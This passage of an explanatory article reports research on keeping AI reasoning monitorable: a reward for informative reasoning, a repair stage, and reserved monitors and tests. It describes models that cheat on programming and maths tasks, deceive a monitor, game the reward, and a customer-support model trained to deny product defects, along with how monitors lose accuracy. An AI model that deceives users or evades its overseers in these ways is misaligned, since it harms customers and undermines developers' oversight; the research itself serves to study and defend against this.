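log(probability of the output after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that output after the reasoning from each attempt)

Suppose the delivery robot writes out its reasoning four times and disables its stop button after one of them. If that reasoning makes disabling the button 90% likely and each of the other three makes it 10% likely, the average is 30% and the reward is log(90/30), or about 1.1. If the robot writes the same reasoning whatever it goes on to do, the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0. The robot therefore earns more reward by writing reasoning that reveals its choice, and calculating the reward requires no monitor or list of forbidden behaviour.

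Adding this reward kept the monitor accurate in the programming and maths tasks, even though the model was still rewarded for looking innocent. The programming model stopped cheating, and the maths model never started. In the Lean task, the model cheated less but didn't stop, and the added reward did less to preserve the monitor's accuracy.

A general score for readable reasoning would not have revealed the damage. A separate language model rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer, from 0 to 4. In the maths task, this rating rose from 2.1 to 3.3 when the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, even though the monitor became less accurate. This result adds to the doubts about the general measure OpenAI used after its accidental grading.

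### Where informative reasoning is not enough

Task reward doesn't always harm monitoring. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on automatically checked answers could make reasoning easier to monitor, mostly in the first 300 steps. The size of the gain depended on the training data, and training on one subject didn't reliably make reasoning in that subject easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues used only tasks with loopholes and encouraged their programming and maths models to find them, so their results may exaggerate the effects of ordinary training.

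A model might also game the reward itself. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with prompts that explained how the score worked. A language model judged that GPT-OSS-120B deliberately tried to exploit the score in about 1% of attempts. The average score hardly changed.

The reward was less effective when the model could not meet its other goals honestly. In one test, a model had to solve equations while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. Even with the added reward, a 7-billion-parameter model misled the monitor about 80% of the time. Combining the reward with better instructions for the monitor restored nearly all of the monitor's accuracy. The reward's weakness is that reasoning only the model can interpret also scores well, because the model's own probabilities determine what counts as informative. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities instead, but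 they did not test this.

### Repairing reasoning that has become uninformative

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues apply the same idea in a separate training stage, with no task reward and no monitor. This stage focuses on the least informative reasoning, because the average could rise without the worst cases improving. It also limits how much the model can change what it does after a given piece of reasoning, because otherwise the model could raise its score by giving its words a private meaning.

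In the most striking test, a customer-support model had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects. The documents also described a monitor that read its reasoning, and the model had become harder to monitor even though no reward had acted on that reasoning. These are the results on questions about products with known defects:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Denied the defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
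| Refused to answer | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Disclosed the defect | 17.3% | 74.6% |
| Share of denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Undetected denials fell from about 34% of all answers to under 2%, because the model lied less often and the monitor caught more of the remaining lies. The monitor was not used in training, so the model had no chance to adapt to it specifically.

The repair was less complete for the programming model that had learned to cheat under a monitor's penalty. Cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4%, so about one attempt in six was still an undetected cheat. Training without the limit on change reduced cheating further, to 10.7%, but the model solved only 20.7% of problems properly, compared with 48.6% with the limit. The monitor also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the attempts that weren't cheats, up from 2.9%.

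Anwar and colleagues also repaired a model that had become harder to monitor after being rewarded for short reasoning. On science questions, they recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in reasoning length, but on competition maths they recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability. They had deliberately damaged the models in all three cases. They have not yet shown that the method can repair failures that arise by accident in stronger systems, or that the repair survives further training.

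### Keeping one signal in reserve

Developers can also train on one safety signal and use another only to check the trained model. Suppose one in ten of a developer's training methods produces a safe model, and a test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 9 safe ones and 9 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being safe. If the developer trains on the test and every model learns to pass it, a model that passes has only a 10% chance of being safe.

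Reserving the test is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six, on average, to get one that passes. But if training on the test made 60% of models safe, the developer would do better to train on it, even if every model then passed and the test became useless.

A reserved test helps only if training on the other signal leaves it intact. Wong and colleagues checked this in three runs. The accuracy of the judge whose verdicts affected the reward fell by 43%, while that of three other language models that played no part in training fell by 30%, 33% and 34%. The estimates are imprecise, and Wong and colleagues think weak judges or poor instructions may be partly to blame. Still, using a different company's model as the reserved test gave much less protection than one would expect from a test kept out of training.

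A different kind of monitor may not be independent either. In other experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-8B against a monitor that was either a language model or a probe, and tracked the monitors they had held back. Training against a weak language model made the probes less accurate, and training against a probe made the language models less accurate. Training against a strong language model made most of the other monitors more accurate. The researchers could not have predicted these patterns, and they studied only one model on one task.

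In those experiments, a reserved monitor's suspicion scores for cheating often fell but stayed higher than its scores for honest work. A developer could correct for this by lowering the monitor's threshold after training. Choosing the new threshold requires some attempts that the developer knows to be cheats, which are easy to get in an experiment but much harder to get in a real system.

### How repeated use wears out the reserve

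A reserved test also loses its value if the developer keeps revising a model until it passes. Suppose each revision gives an unsafe model a new 10% chance of passing without making it any safer. With the same test and the same one safe model in ten, the results are:

| Versions of each model the developer is willing to try | Unsafe models that eventually pass | Chance that a passing model is safe |
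|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

After 20 versions, passing the test is hardly any evidence of safety, although no version ever trained on it.

Discarding a failed model and starting again with an unrelated method avoids this. The chance that a model which passes the test is safe then stays at 50%, however many models fail before it. But one team's methods are rarely unrelated, so a long run of failures suggests that fewer than one in ten of them work. If only one model in 100 is safe, a model that passes has an 8% chance of being safe.

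Developers also have to choose when to check reserved monitors. These monitors tend to lose accuracy gradually, so checking them several times during training can reveal the damage early enough to stop. But if the developer adjusts the training after each check and continues, the checks become part of how the model is selected, which makes the final check less informative.
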